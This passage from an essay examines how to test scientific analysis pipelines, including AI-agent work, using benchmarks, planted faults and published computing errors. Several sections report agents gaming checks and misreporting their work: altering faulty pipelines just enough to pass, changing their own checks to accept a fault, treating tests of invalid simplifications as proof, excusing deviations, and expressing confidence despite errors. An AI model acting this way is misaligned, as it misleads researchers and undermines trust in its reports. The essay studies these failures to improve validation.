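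The arithmetic also changes if an agent can revise its work until it passes. Suppose it repairs 80 of the 120 faulty pipelines that the check flagged, and alters the other 40 just enough to pass. If the correct pipelines stay correct, all 1,000 now pass and 120 of them are faulty, so the chance that a passing pipeline is faulty rises from 9.5% to 12%. A second check that the agent never sees would avoid this problem.

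### Planted faults and real failures

*Rules to Tools* shows how far a test with planted faults can overestimate a detection rate. Ning and colleagues prepared 14 checks for seven tasks from SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. The checks raised no false alarms in 36 evaluations on programs the benchmark had accepted, and they detected all seven faults the team planted, one per task.

But the checks flagged only one of seven programs that had actually failed the benchmark. The checks for a separate set of eight tasks flagged two of eight failed programs.

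Detecting all seven planted faults implies a detection rate of at least 65%, at 95% confidence, while detecting one of the seven faulty real programs implies a rate between 0.4% and 58%. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The team had designed each planted fault to break a rule that one of the checks tested, whereas most of the real programs failed for other reasons. If the checks detect one error in seven and raise no false alarms, a pass lowers a 20% chance of error only to about 18%.

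The main experiment tested whether ready-made checks help an agent repair such programs. An agent based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made two attempts to repair each of the 15 failed programs under each of two conditions. In one, it received written rules, including the test inputs and tolerances, and could write its own code to apply them. In the other, it received the same rules and a program that applied them.

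| Set of tasks | Repairs with written rules | Repairs with ready-made checks |
|---|---|---|
| First eight | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Other seven | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Total | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The difference could easily be due to chance. The ready-made checks did better on three tasks, the written rules did better on one, and the two tied on 11. If the two conditions were equally good, four untied tasks would split at least as unevenly as three to one 62.5% of the time (10 of the 16 possible outcomes). For the first eight tasks, the difference in success rate was 12.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −12.5 to 43.75. For the other seven, it was about 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 21.

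Even if the difference is real, better detection may not explain it. In two of the three tasks that favoured the ready-made checks, the starting program already passed every check. In one of these two, the agent ran its own code and found mistakes in how the program calculated pressure and treated the simulation's boundaries. In another comparison, on 12 tasks, each condition produced 13 repairs in 24 attempts. The ready-made checks raised the computing time for running code by 87% across the 15 tasks, and the team didn't record how long the checks took to write.

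### When agents write the checks

An agent can write checks much faster than a person, but the checks may test for what the program does instead of what it is required to do. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. These are general software tasks, not scientific analyses. Each agent received a written requirement and a reference program, then wrote checks and test inputs.

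The researchers ran the checks on the correct reference program, a version that broke the requirement, and one or more alternative versions that satisfied it. Checks counted as faithful if they rejected the faulty version and accepted all the correct ones.

| Model | Detected the fault | Raised a false alarm | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
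| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol detected the most faults, but its extra false alarms left it slightly behind GLM-5.3. A conventional test with only one correct program would have missed many of these false alarms. The faults were deliberately hard to detect, since each had to get past the project's own tests.

Most of the faults the agents missed would have gone undetected even with better test inputs. Zhong and colleagues took these faults and, where possible, ran the agents' checks on inputs known to expose them. For Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, about three-quarters of the missed faults still went undetected.

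The researchers then repeated 100 of the tasks with the faulty version as the reference program. They had told the agents to follow the written requirement, but not whether the reference satisfied it. The share of faithful checks fell by 19 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 29 for GLM-5.3 and 31 for Claude Opus 5.

The agents went wrong in two ways. When their checks rejected the faulty reference, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually concluded that the checks were wrong and often changed them to accept the fault. Their detection rates fell by 33 and 31 points. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually blamed the program, and their detection rates barely changed. But their checks tested for things that the requirement didn't specify, so they rejected the correct program far more often than before. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks rejected it in 29% of tasks, up from 4%.

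Charoosaei and colleagues found the same tendency in software that scientists use. They planted faults in 145 past updates to SciPy (numerical methods), pandas (data tables) and Qiskit (quantum computing), then had a language model write tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% detected the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions.

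Many test-writing systems make this worse by keeping a test only if it passes on the current code. This rule discards every test that reveals a fault in that code, but keeps tests that expect the faulty behavior and fail when somebody fixes it. After several later updates, 83% to 91% of the tests that expected faulty behavior still failed when the fault was fixed.

### Old software as the reference

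When an agent rewrites an existing program, the old program's output can serve as the known answers. The researcher runs both versions on the same data and compares their output. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) summarizes eight projects in which scientists used agents to maintain, rewrite or extend research software, and several of these projects used this method. OpenAI reports that the agents often expressed confidence when their work contained clear errors.

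In the full report, Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues say that agents worked best when the researchers had an external reference, such as the old program's output, which the new output had to match exactly. When the researchers didn't expect exact agreement, they set a tolerance before seeing the results. People remained the main judges of success in seven of the eight projects.

The report is not a controlled study. OpenAI, which sells one of the agents involved, collected the cases after the work was finished and didn't reproduce all the results. The report's warnings about the agents are more persuasive than its praise, because the warnings run against OpenAI's commercial interest.

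The cases also show how a comparison with old software can mislead. One agent wrote a replacement for STAR, a program that matches RNA reads to a genome, and the two programs agreed on about 99.8% of 10,000 yeast reads. According to a review of the case studies by AgentPedia, a website with guides to coding agents, running the new program in a larger workflow exposed further faults. Some output fields that the 99.8% figure didn't cover were missing, which made a later program's estimates of gene activity less accurate.

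In another project, agents extended a package for Bayesian statistics. AgentPedia reports that one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the reference, but 11 of its 14 average coefficients failed the agreed criteria. As with the spike-ins, a high correlation alone doesn't establish accuracy. In a different part of the project, SBC revealed that the program misjudged how the parameters varied together, although the average estimates looked right.

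Agents also produced unsound evidence for their own work. In a data-compression project, they sometimes replaced a method with an invalid simplification, wrote tests for the simplified version and treated passing them as proof. According to the blog post *Tests All Passed, But AI Still Wrote Wrong Code*, agents on a project called RustQC wrote long explanations of why deviations from the reference were scientifically reasonable or within tolerance. Setting the tolerance in advance and preventing the agent from changing it leaves less room for such excuses.

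Running code can reveal errors that reviewers miss when they read it. Henriksson's agents checked large translated programs file by file, and each file had to pass two consecutive reviews without complaint. Comparing the translated programs with the originals on real data still revealed errors.

Matching the old program exactly is also the wrong goal if its output contains a known fault. HelixForge, one of the projects in OpenAI's report, replaced BamSurgeon, the program that plants mutations in real DNA reads. BamSurgeon realigns the altered reads, which leaves a detectable trace in the data. HelixForge's developers report that their version nearly eliminates this trace, although they haven't published their code or raw results. An agent required to match BamSurgeon's output exactly would have had to reproduce the trace too.

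## Published analysis errors and the checks that would have caught them

Planted faults only partly resemble real ones, so it also helps to try the checks on published errors. In six well-documented cases, the original researchers or others later worked out what went wrong in the computation.

### A reversed sign in protein crystallography

In 2001, Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute published an incorrect structure of MsbA, a protein that moves molecules across bacterial membranes. By 2005 it had published four more papers with incorrect structures of MsbA or another transporter, EmrE.

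Crystallographers shine X-rays through a protein crystal and use the pattern of spots to map the protein's electrons. The spots come in pairs, and heavy atoms in the crystal make one spot in each pair slightly brighter than the other. The sign of that difference distinguishes the protein from its mirror image. *Retraction for Ma and Chang, Structure of the multidrug resistance efflux transporter* (2007) reports that an in-house program had reversed the sign.

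The laboratory's maps were therefore mirror images of the correct maps. Natural proteins form right-handed helices, and the team fitted right-handed helices into a map of left-handed ones, which put nearly every atom in the wrong place.

In *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, Jeffrey (2009) deliberately repeated the mistake on two sound data sets. Reversing the sign barely changed the usual quality statistics. Comparing part of MsbA with a similar part of a known protein would not have caught the mistake either. For MsbA from one of the two bacterial species Jeffrey tested, the wrong structure matched the known protein slightly better than the correct one did.

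A known-answer check on a protein with an established structure would have revealed the program's error, but only at high enough resolution. At 1.8 ångströms (smaller numbers mean finer detail), Jeffrey's reversed data gave a map that fitted mirror-image amino acids, an obvious sign of trouble. At 4.5 ångströms, the resolution of the first MsbA study, it is very hard to see which way the helices twist, so the faulty program would probably have passed a test on another crystal with similarly low-resolution data.

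Other scientists had doubts early on. One told The Scientist that his or her group "knew it was wrong but couldn't prove why" (*Retracted structures*). The EmrE structures were completely different from one that another team had already obtained by electron microscopy (Korkhov and Tate, 2009, *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE*). The error came to light in 2006, when other laboratories published conflicting evidence. Meanwhile, some researchers could not publish results that contradicted the false structures, and at least one lost a grant application, according to a commentary quoted in *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (Third Bit, 2007).

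### Shifted genes and reversed labels

In 2006, Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University reported that gene activity in lab-grown cancer cells could predict which drugs would help a patient. They compared cells that a drug killed easily with cells that resisted it, picked the genes whose activity differed most, and looked for the same pattern in patients' tumours. Doctors soon used such predictions to assign patients to treatments in clinical trials.

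Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, reconstructed the analyses from the published files. For the drug cisplatin, the genes on the published list did not separate sensitive cells from resistant ones, because the list named each correct gene's neighbour in the data table. When they moved each gene down one row, a clear separation appeared, and the Duke group's software reproduced the published figure exactly.

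Four of the 45 entries still did not match. They included the DNA repair genes ERCC1 and ERCC4, which the cisplatin paper had cited as biological support for its result. Two of the four could not have come from the experiment, because its chips did not measure them. Anyone who checked only whether the list made biological sense would have found these entries reassuring.

A separate mistake reversed the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" for several drugs, which could steer patients towards drugs that would not help them. The "sensitive" group for doxorubicin, also known as adriamycin, included the cell line NCI/ADR-RES, short for "adriamycin resistant". In the patient data, only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and some were labelled both sensitive and resistant.

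A researcher could have caught the shift and the reversal by planting in the data one gene that is much more active in the resistant cells. The shifted pipeline would output the wrong gene, and the reversed one would link the gene to sensitivity. Reordering the rows would also expose the shift, because each gene would get a new neighbour. Counting the rows would not expose it, because no rows are missing.

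When Baggerly and Coombes ran the method without these errors, its predictions were no better than chance. Potti's team retracted the 2006 paper in 2011. In 2015, the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had included false data in published papers, so some of the discrepancies may not have been honest mistakes.

### Spreadsheet errors in economics and genetics

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010) reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had average growth of −0.1% a year. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, could not reproduce the figure and obtained the spreadsheet from Reinhart and Rogoff. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) reported that a formula covered only 15 of the 20 countries, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

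Of these five, only Belgium affected the high-debt average, because the others had no high-debt years in the data Reinhart and Rogoff used. Belgium's growth in those years averaged about 2.6%. Adding it to the seven countries already in the average gives (7 × −0.1 + 2.6)/8, or about 0.2%, so the missing rows account for only about 0.3 percentage points.

Most of the remaining dispute is about choices of weighting and data. Reinhart and Rogoff gave every country equal weight, so New Zealand's single high-debt year, with growth of −7.6%, counted as much as 19 British years that averaged 2.4%. Herndon and colleagues weighted every year equally, added some early postwar years that the original analysis had left out, and got average growth of 2.2% at high debt. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended their weighting, which stops a country with a long spell of high debt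 from dominating the average. They also pointed out that growth was lower at high debt even in their critics' figures.

Counting the countries in the average would have revealed the missing rows. No check can show which weighting is right, because the two averages measure different things. An agent facing such a choice should report both averages.

Excel has corrupted published genetics data by converting gene names to dates, such as SEPT2 to 2-Sep and MARCH1 to 1-Mar. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016) describes an automated search of Excel files published in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained such errors. *Gene Updater* reports date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene names (34.6%) in a sample from June 2022. These rates don't show that the problem has grown, because the first is a share of papers and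 the second is a share of files.

Geneticists have renamed the vulnerable human and mouse genes, but *Gene name errors* (2021) still found 1,544 vulnerable names across 104 kinds of organism.

The surveys covered supplementary files, so they don't measure how often these errors changed a paper's conclusions. The errors may do damage later, when another researcher or an agent matches a gene list to other data by name and loses the affected genes. Some of the original names can't be recovered from the date alone, because MARC1 and MARCH1 are converted to the same one.

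Comparing each gene name with an official list would catch the names that Excel converted to dates. Counting rows would not, because the conversion doesn't remove any. A test with ERCC spike-ins would also miss the error, because Excel doesn't convert their names to dates.

### A result that depended on file order

Bhandari Neupane, Neupane and colleagues (2019) used published Python scripts to help identify compounds from a cyanobacterium. The scripts process calculated NMR shifts, which chemists compare with measured ones to determine a molecule's structure. They found that the scripts' results depended on the operating system.

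The scripts relied on the order in which the operating system listed their input files, which varies between systems. A flexible molecule takes several shapes, and its shift is the average of their shifts, weighted by how common each shape is. Suppose 90% of the molecules have shape A, with a shift of 170 parts per million, and 10% have shape B, with a shift of 180. The correct average is 171. If the files are out of order and the script swaps the two shifts, it returns 179.

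The scripts would have passed a known-answer check on a computer that happened to list the files in the correct order. Shuffling the file list before the scripts read it would have exposed the fault on any computer. The same test is useful for an agent's script that will move from a laptop to a computing cluster.

### Cancer signatures from empty data

In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that 32 of 33 cancer types had a distinctive mix of microbes. Most of their machine-learning models identified the cancer type with 95% to 100% accuracy. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues became suspicious because some of the models relied on microbes known only from places such as the ocean or extreme environments. *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023) describes the two errors they found.

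The first error was in the read counts. Poore's team had compared the tumours' DNA with a database that contained no human genome but many draft bacterial genomes, some of them contaminated with human DNA, so they counted millions of human reads as bacterial. In bladder cancer samples, their average count for *Streptococcus* was 560,000 reads, while Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

The second error arose during normalization, which was meant to remove differences between laboratories. The 79 samples of one adrenal cancer contained no reads from a virus called *Hepandensovirus*. Normalization gave 71 of them the same value, about 3.0789, and only 77 of the other samples had a value that low. A model could therefore recognize this cancer by a value that normalization had introduced.

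Gihawi and colleagues selected samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, then used the original code to train models on the corresponding normalized values. Although the raw data contained no information, the models detected the right cancer with a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%.

Shuffling the cancer types among the samples before normalization would probably have exposed this error. Gihawi and colleagues suspect that the normalization step used the cancer types, in which case it would have created signatures for the shuffled types too. Shuffling after normalization would have missed the error, because the artificial values would no longer match the labels and the models would fail, as they should when labels are shuffled.

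Detecting the counting error requires a different control, such as human cells grown without microbes. A mock community made only of microbes would not have revealed the error, because it contains no human DNA to miscount.

The journal retracted the paper in June 2024, after it had been cited 610 times, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024). The original team had defended its findings that February in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. Rob Knight, who led the study, later said that the retraction was warranted but that the major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

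At least a dozen other studies had used the data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin retracted one of them after they repeated their work with an updated pipeline and could not reproduce their results (*Retraction Note*). Some links between microbes and tumours may still be real. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (2026) found many reported links unreliable, but its laboratory tests showed that one bacterium makes oral cancer cells grow faster.

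### Cases against checks

In the next table, a check counts as catching a case if it would have flagged at least one of the computing errors in that case. "Counts and names" means checking that no rows are missing or duplicated and that every name is valid. "Existing knowledge" means checking whether the result fits what scientists already know.

| Case | Known-answer check | Null data | Counts and names | Reordered input | Existing knowledge |
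|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang's proteins | If the image is sharp | No | No | No | Yes |
| Duke drug predictions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reinhart and Rogoff's missing rows | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gene names as dates | If a vulnerable gene is included | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chemistry scripts | On some computers | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cancer microbiome | If human DNA is included | Yes | No | No | Yes |
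| Cases caught | 2 to 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A known-answer check could have caught all six errors, but four of them would have gone undetected if the test case had been unsuitable. Checking counts and names and reordering the input take much less work, and together these checks would have caught four of the six.

These totals are not detection rates, because the table includes only errors that somebody found and omits mistakes that escape every check. It is also easy to design the right test once the fault is known. Even if the six cases were a random sample, catching three would give a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 88% for the true detection rate. A different selection of cases would also change the ranking. Including the brain-imaging false positives would raise the score for null data, including the black-plastic error would give order-of-magnitude estimates a success, and including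 the Mars Climate Orbiter would add another case for known-answer checks.

### How common published errors are

Nobody knows how many published analyses contain errors like these, partly because outsiders often cannot rerun the analyses. Baggerly and Coombes cite a 2009 survey of 18 papers in *Nature Genetics*, which found that 10 were impossible to reproduce even in principle.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) counted a broader class of mistakes by having GPT-5 check 2,500 AI papers for objective errors, such as wrong formulas or numbers in the text that contradict a table. A second pass removed false alarms. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the average number of flagged errors per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

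These counts are of errors the tool flagged, not confirmed mistakes. The researchers reviewed 316 flagged errors from 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%). They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the tool found 60% of them. If both rates held for every paper, 5.9 flagged errors would correspond to about eight real ones (5.9 × 0.83/0.60). The rates may not hold, because all 60 papers had at least one error the tool rated potentially serious, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

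The rise is also uncertain. In 2024, NeurIPS began requiring authors to put appendices in the main file, which gave the tool more text to search. The count still rose when Bianchi and colleagues limited the search to the first ten pages, but the tool might raise more false alarms on newer papers.

Most of the errors were minor, and more than half were in mathematics or formulas. The tool checked only the finished papers, so it could not have detected a reversed sign in a laboratory's own program or a spreadsheet formula that omitted the last five rows.

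## Why pipelines that pass reference tests fail on real data

A pipeline can return the right answer on test data and still be wrong about the real data. This can happen for four reasons:

- The reference is easier to analyse than the real sample.
- The simulator that made the test data shares the method's assumptions.
- Someone tuned the pipeline on the reference.
- The error lies in a choice that the reference doesn't test.

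### References that are easier than real samples

Genetic tests can miss hard-to-detect variants, such as long insertions, small changes in the number of copies of a gene segment, and variants in repetitive DNA. *One in seven pathogenic variants can be challenging to detect by NGS* (NGS is the standard modern method of sequencing) describes a trial in which ten laboratory workflows analysed synthetic samples with 13 such variants. Only three workflows found all 13 variants, and only two of the variants were found by all ten workflows. Some also had trouble with 11 easier insertions and deletions.

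Patients often carry such variants. One of the better workflows was later used to test more than 450,000 patients, and 13.8% of the disease-causing variants it found were of the difficult kinds. The true share may be higher, because the count leaves out any variants the workflow missed.

Suppose a pipeline finds 99% of easy variants and 60% of difficult ones. If 2% of the variants in the reference sample are difficult, the pipeline will find 98.2% of them overall (0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.60). If 13.8% of the patients' variants are difficult, it will find only 93.6%, and its miss rate will be more than three times the rate measured in the test. A truth set that leaves out the hardest regions, as Genome in a Bottle's does, can hide this difference completely.

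### Simulators that share the method's assumptions

As in the tests of SBC, a simulator can't expose a false assumption that it shares with the analysis. DESeq2 and edgeR, two popular programs for comparing gene activity between groups, assume that a gene's read counts follow a negative binomial distribution. A gene with an average count of *μ* then has a variance of *μ* + *φμ*², where the program estimates the dispersion *φ* from the data. The assumption helps the programs work with only two or three samples per group, but outliers (extreme values that don't fit the distribution) can distort their results.

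Li, Ge and colleagues (2022) write in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods* that earlier evaluations had used small simulated data sets. They instead tested differential expression programs on 13 real data sets with 100 to 1,376 samples each. One contained 51 melanoma samples taken before an immunotherapy and 58 taken during it. They made null data from it by shuffling the "before" and "during" labels 1,000 times.

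| Result | DESeq2 | edgeR |
|---|---|---|
| Genes reported in the real data | 144 | 319 |
| Shuffled data sets with more reported genes than the real data | 85% | 79% |
| Genes from the real data that also appeared in at least half of the shuffled data sets | 22 | 194 |

The two programs agreed on only 36 genes in the real data. Across the 13 data sets, the programs' actual false discovery rates sometimes exceeded 20% when the stated rate was 5%.

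The false positives could easily have convinced a biologist. Genes with larger differences in the real data were more likely to be flagged in the shuffled data, and many of the false positives were genes with immune functions, as one would expect of real findings in an immunotherapy study.

Li and colleagues blamed outliers. They found them in every gene that the programs had falsely reported in at least 10% of the shuffled data sets. They recommended the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the order of the values instead of their size, so a single extreme value has little influence. However, at a strict threshold, the test had almost no power to find real differences with fewer than eight samples per group. It also can't adjust for confounders by itself.

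### Replies to the gene-expression study

Hejblum, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations*, shared the concern about DESeq2 and edgeR but found a fault in a second experiment by Li's team. To compare six methods, the team had shuffled most genes' counts and left other genes unchanged as known positives. Five of the methods then normalized the data, which created false differences.

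For example, suppose a shuffled gene averages 100 reads in both groups, but the unshuffled genes give one group 20 million reads per sample and the other 25 million. Normalization turns the gene's equal counts into 5 and 4 reads per million. A method that reports this difference is handling its input correctly, but the shuffled-data test counts the gene as a false positive. The Wilcoxon test avoided this problem only because Li's team ran it without normalization. When Hejblum's team ran it on normalized data, its false-positive rate also exceeded the stated rate.

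Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) accepted this criticism in their reply, *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"*. Their main finding still holds because it came from data in which no gene truly differed between the groups. The two teams still disagree about the best alternative. Hejblum's team favours dearseq, which it developed, while Li's team prefers the Wilcoxon test.

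Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods*, proposed continuing to use edgeR and DESeq2 but limiting the outliers. For each gene, they replaced every value above a chosen percentile with the value at that percentile. With the 93rd percentile as the cutoff, edgeR reported 99.8% fewer genes in the shuffled data on average, and DESeq2 reported 98.2% fewer.

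Outliers explain only part of the excess error. When Ge and colleagues simulated data without outliers, using the negative binomial distribution that both programs assume, the programs still exceeded their stated rates. They suspect that the programs estimate the dispersion badly. A simulator that shared the programs' assumption could therefore have revealed part of the problem, and some earlier simulation studies had reported too many false positives. But such a simulator could not have revealed the errors that real outliers cause.

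A researcher whose agent uses either program on a large study can shuffle the study's labels and count the genes the program then reports. This doesn't work well in small studies because there are too few ways to assign the labels. With three samples per group, for example, there are only 20.

### How closely simulators match real data

Simulated data are especially common in tests of methods for single-cell sequencing, which measures gene activity in individual cells. Crowell, Morillo Leonardo and colleagues (2023), in *The shaky foundations of simulating single-cell RNA sequencing data*, point out that many comparisons of analysis methods take their known answers from simulated data, so the results carry over to real cells only if the simulated data are good enough.

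Cao, Yang and Yang (2021), in *A benchmark study of simulation methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, tested 12 simulators against 35 real data sets. The simulators differed in quality, and some features of real data were harder to reproduce than others. A simulator can match every gene's average count but generate each gene independently, whereas the counts of real genes often rise and fall together. A method that wrongly assumes independence would pass a test on that simulated data. Liang, Torkel and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task benchmarking of spatially resolved gene expression simulation models*, later built a similar test for simulators that also reproduce where in a tissue each measurement comes from.

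Tests of language models also use synthetic data. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, built SDABench, which has 527 questions about real data sets and 6,000 about synthetic ones. They tested 15 models on the synthetic questions and three on the real ones.

Broadly, the same kinds of question were difficult in the synthetic and real sets. But familiar column names in the real tables made questions about scientific mechanisms easier, while inconsistent formats and noisy variables made open-ended exploration harder. A score on synthetic data can therefore be too low for mechanism questions and too high for exploration. The models answered directly, so these results don't show how scores would differ for agents that run code.

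### Pipelines tuned on the reference

When developers adjust a pipeline to score better on a reference, some of the adjustments may help only with that reference. This may have happened when researchers retrained DeepVariant.

SDABench provides a more extreme example. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 5% of the open-ended synthetic questions correctly. After training on other questions from the same collection, it answered 55% correctly, close to GPT-5.4's 58%. Shi and colleagues had split the collection by question rather than by data set, so the model had probably trained on many of the tables and question templates used in the test. Its score is therefore poor evidence that it can analyse an unfamiliar data set almost as well as GPT-5.4.

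Tuning can be as simple as choosing a cutoff. Yang and colleagues tried three cutoffs for outliers, and the strictest kept edgeR's false positives near the 5% target in shuffled data. Ge and colleagues tried the same cutoffs on simulated data that included real differences, and edgeR's false positives exceeded its stated rate with all three. Ge and colleagues also object to choosing a cutoff and testing for differences on the same data, because this can invalidate the test.

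### Choices that the reference doesn't test

Even when a correct program runs on realistic data, its result depends on choices about what to compare and what to adjust for. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* measured the effect of such choices with agents based on four models from 2025. In each run, an agent received one of three data sets, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate. Another model then checked whether the analysis was valid, and 3,303 of the 4,946 runs passed.

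One hypothesis was that people who watch more TV news have policy views that more closely match the ideology they claim. Estimates from the runs that passed ranged from negative to positive. The agents had chosen different control variables, regression methods, and ways of calculating standard errors and combining election years.

Instructions to pursue a supportive result at any cost raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points compared with instructions to be sceptical, depending on the data set. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The validity check rejected 57% of the runs with the most extreme instructions and 23% of those with neutral ones, which narrowed the gap in support between instructions but didn't close it.

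Some of the remaining disagreement may come from mistakes rather than defensible choices. The checking model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts, and it sometimes missed cases where an agent had misread the direction of an effect.

A known-answer check can't settle which choice is right, because the person who builds the check must first decide how the world works. Suppose a regression of the mismatch between people's views and their claimed ideology gives

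mismatch = 0.1 × TV news − 0.4 × interest in politics

with every variable in standard deviations. If TV news and political interest have a correlation of 0.5, leaving interest out changes the coefficient for TV news to 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or −0.1. Two simulators can produce data with exactly these correlations but have different true effects.

| How the simulator works | True effect of TV news | Estimate without interest | Estimate with interest |
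|---|---|---|---|
| Interest makes people watch more news | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Watching news makes people more interested | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Adjusting for interest gives the right answer in the first case and the wrong one in the second, so each pipeline passes one test and fails the other. We can't tell from the correlations in the real data which simulator is realistic.

Researchers can measure how much analytic choices matter by running many agents and reporting all the results, along with the exact prompts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* describes a test in which agents received the written method of one human team that had studied red cards in football. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. A detailed method can therefore reduce disagreement, but agreement doesn't show that the method is right.

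### The argument that only new experiments can settle a claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that more analysis can't solve this problem. Their argument has five premises:

1. A coding agent can run each version of a program against tests, and every failed test rules out a wrong program.
2. A scientific claim is about nature, and an agent that only analyses existing data can't collect new evidence about nature.
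3. Trying more models on the same data produces more explanations that fit, without showing which one is true.
4. Agents make such analyses almost free, and journals favour positive results, so plausible claims will multiply faster than scientists can test them.
5. Experiments and independent replications can rule out whole classes of explanation.

They conclude that scientists should treat an agent's findings as hypotheses until experiments confirm them. Until then, they want every claim to come with serious attempts to refute it, which agents can also make with little effort. They expect the problem to be short-lived because agents will eventually run automated laboratories.

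In one demonstration, two agents analysed the same US health survey. One was asked to find a link between higher vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. The first reported that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower on a 27-point scale for every additional 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second found no significant link.

The demonstration is weaker than it looks because the prompts prescribed different methods. The first agent had to use the survey's weights and adjust for income, education and smoking, among other things, while the second had to ignore the weights and adjust for little more than age and sex. The results also don't strictly conflict. In the same units, the second agent's interval runs from a fall of 0.050 points to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate.

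The third premise is also too strong, because existing data can sometimes rule out an explanation. In the vaccine study, for example, the deaths before the flu season ruled one out. Fa and Culjak themselves praise POPPER, a system of agents that tries to refute hypotheses using existing databases, although they don't consider such tests a substitute for experiments.

Researchers need to check the computation even if the conclusion is right, because somebody has to analyse any new experiment too. A pipeline that swaps the treatment and control groups will reverse the result of a perfect randomized trial, and a replication that reuses the pipeline will repeat the mistake. A known-answer check takes far less time than a trial, so it makes sense to run it first.

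### Making the test more like the real analysis

Researchers can make reference tests better predictors of performance on real data by using references that are as difficult as the real samples. A laboratory that expects one in seven disease-causing variants to be difficult needs a reference with enough difficult variants to measure how well its pipeline detects them. A workflow that finds all 13 difficult variants in the ten-workflow trial could still miss up to 21% of such variants, at 95% confidence.

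Scores should also be separate for each level of difficulty or kind of task. GPT-5.4 averaged 58% on the synthetic questions in SDABench, but it scored 95% on descriptive questions and 35% on predictive ones. The average therefore greatly overstates its performance for a researcher who wants forecasts. With separate scores, the researcher can calculate a new average weighted by the mix of tasks in the real work.

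To detect tuning, the researcher needs a reference that the developers have never used. *Towards accurate indel calling for oncopanel sequencing through an international pipeline competition* describes a contest that tested pipelines on such a reference. Teams developed their pipelines on data from two cancer gene panels, then had two weeks to run them on data from a third without changing any settings.

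A planted signal should be as strong as the effect the researcher wants to claim. Suppose a pipeline estimates a lake's warming trend with a standard error of 0.10 °C per decade and tests it at the 5% level. It will detect a planted trend of 1.0 °C per decade almost every time, a trend of 0.30 about 85% of the time, and a trend of 0.10 only about 17% of the time. If the agent claims a warming trend of 0.10, the pipeline's success with the 1.0 trend is almost no evidence that it can reliably detect one that small.

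## Proficiency testing and method validation in regulated laboratories

Clinical and pharmaceutical laboratories have long had to show that a method that works on a reference also works on the next real sample. They validate the method before using it, run control samples alongside the real ones, and analyse samples that an outside body sends during the year. Daily controls can reveal faults that develop after validation, such as a worn-out lamp, but a laboratory that prepares its own controls may build its own mistakes into them. The outside samples help expose those mistakes.

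### Validation before use

The ICH, an international body that harmonizes drug rules, publishes a guideline on validating laboratory tests of medicines. The European Medicines Agency's edition, *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023), took effect in June 2024. The table translates the guideline's main validation properties into tests of the lake pipeline.

| Property | Meaning in the laboratory | Test of the lake pipeline |
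|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Results agree with the accepted value | Run the agent on invented tables with weak, medium and strong trends |
| Precision | Repeated results agree with one another | Repeat one table several times, then vary the day, the computer and the wording |
| Specificity | Other substances don't affect the result | Use tables in which only the air temperature rises |
| Detection limit | The smallest amount the method can detect | Plant weaker and weaker trends |
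| Range | The interval in which results are accurate and precise | Repeat the first two tests at both extremes |

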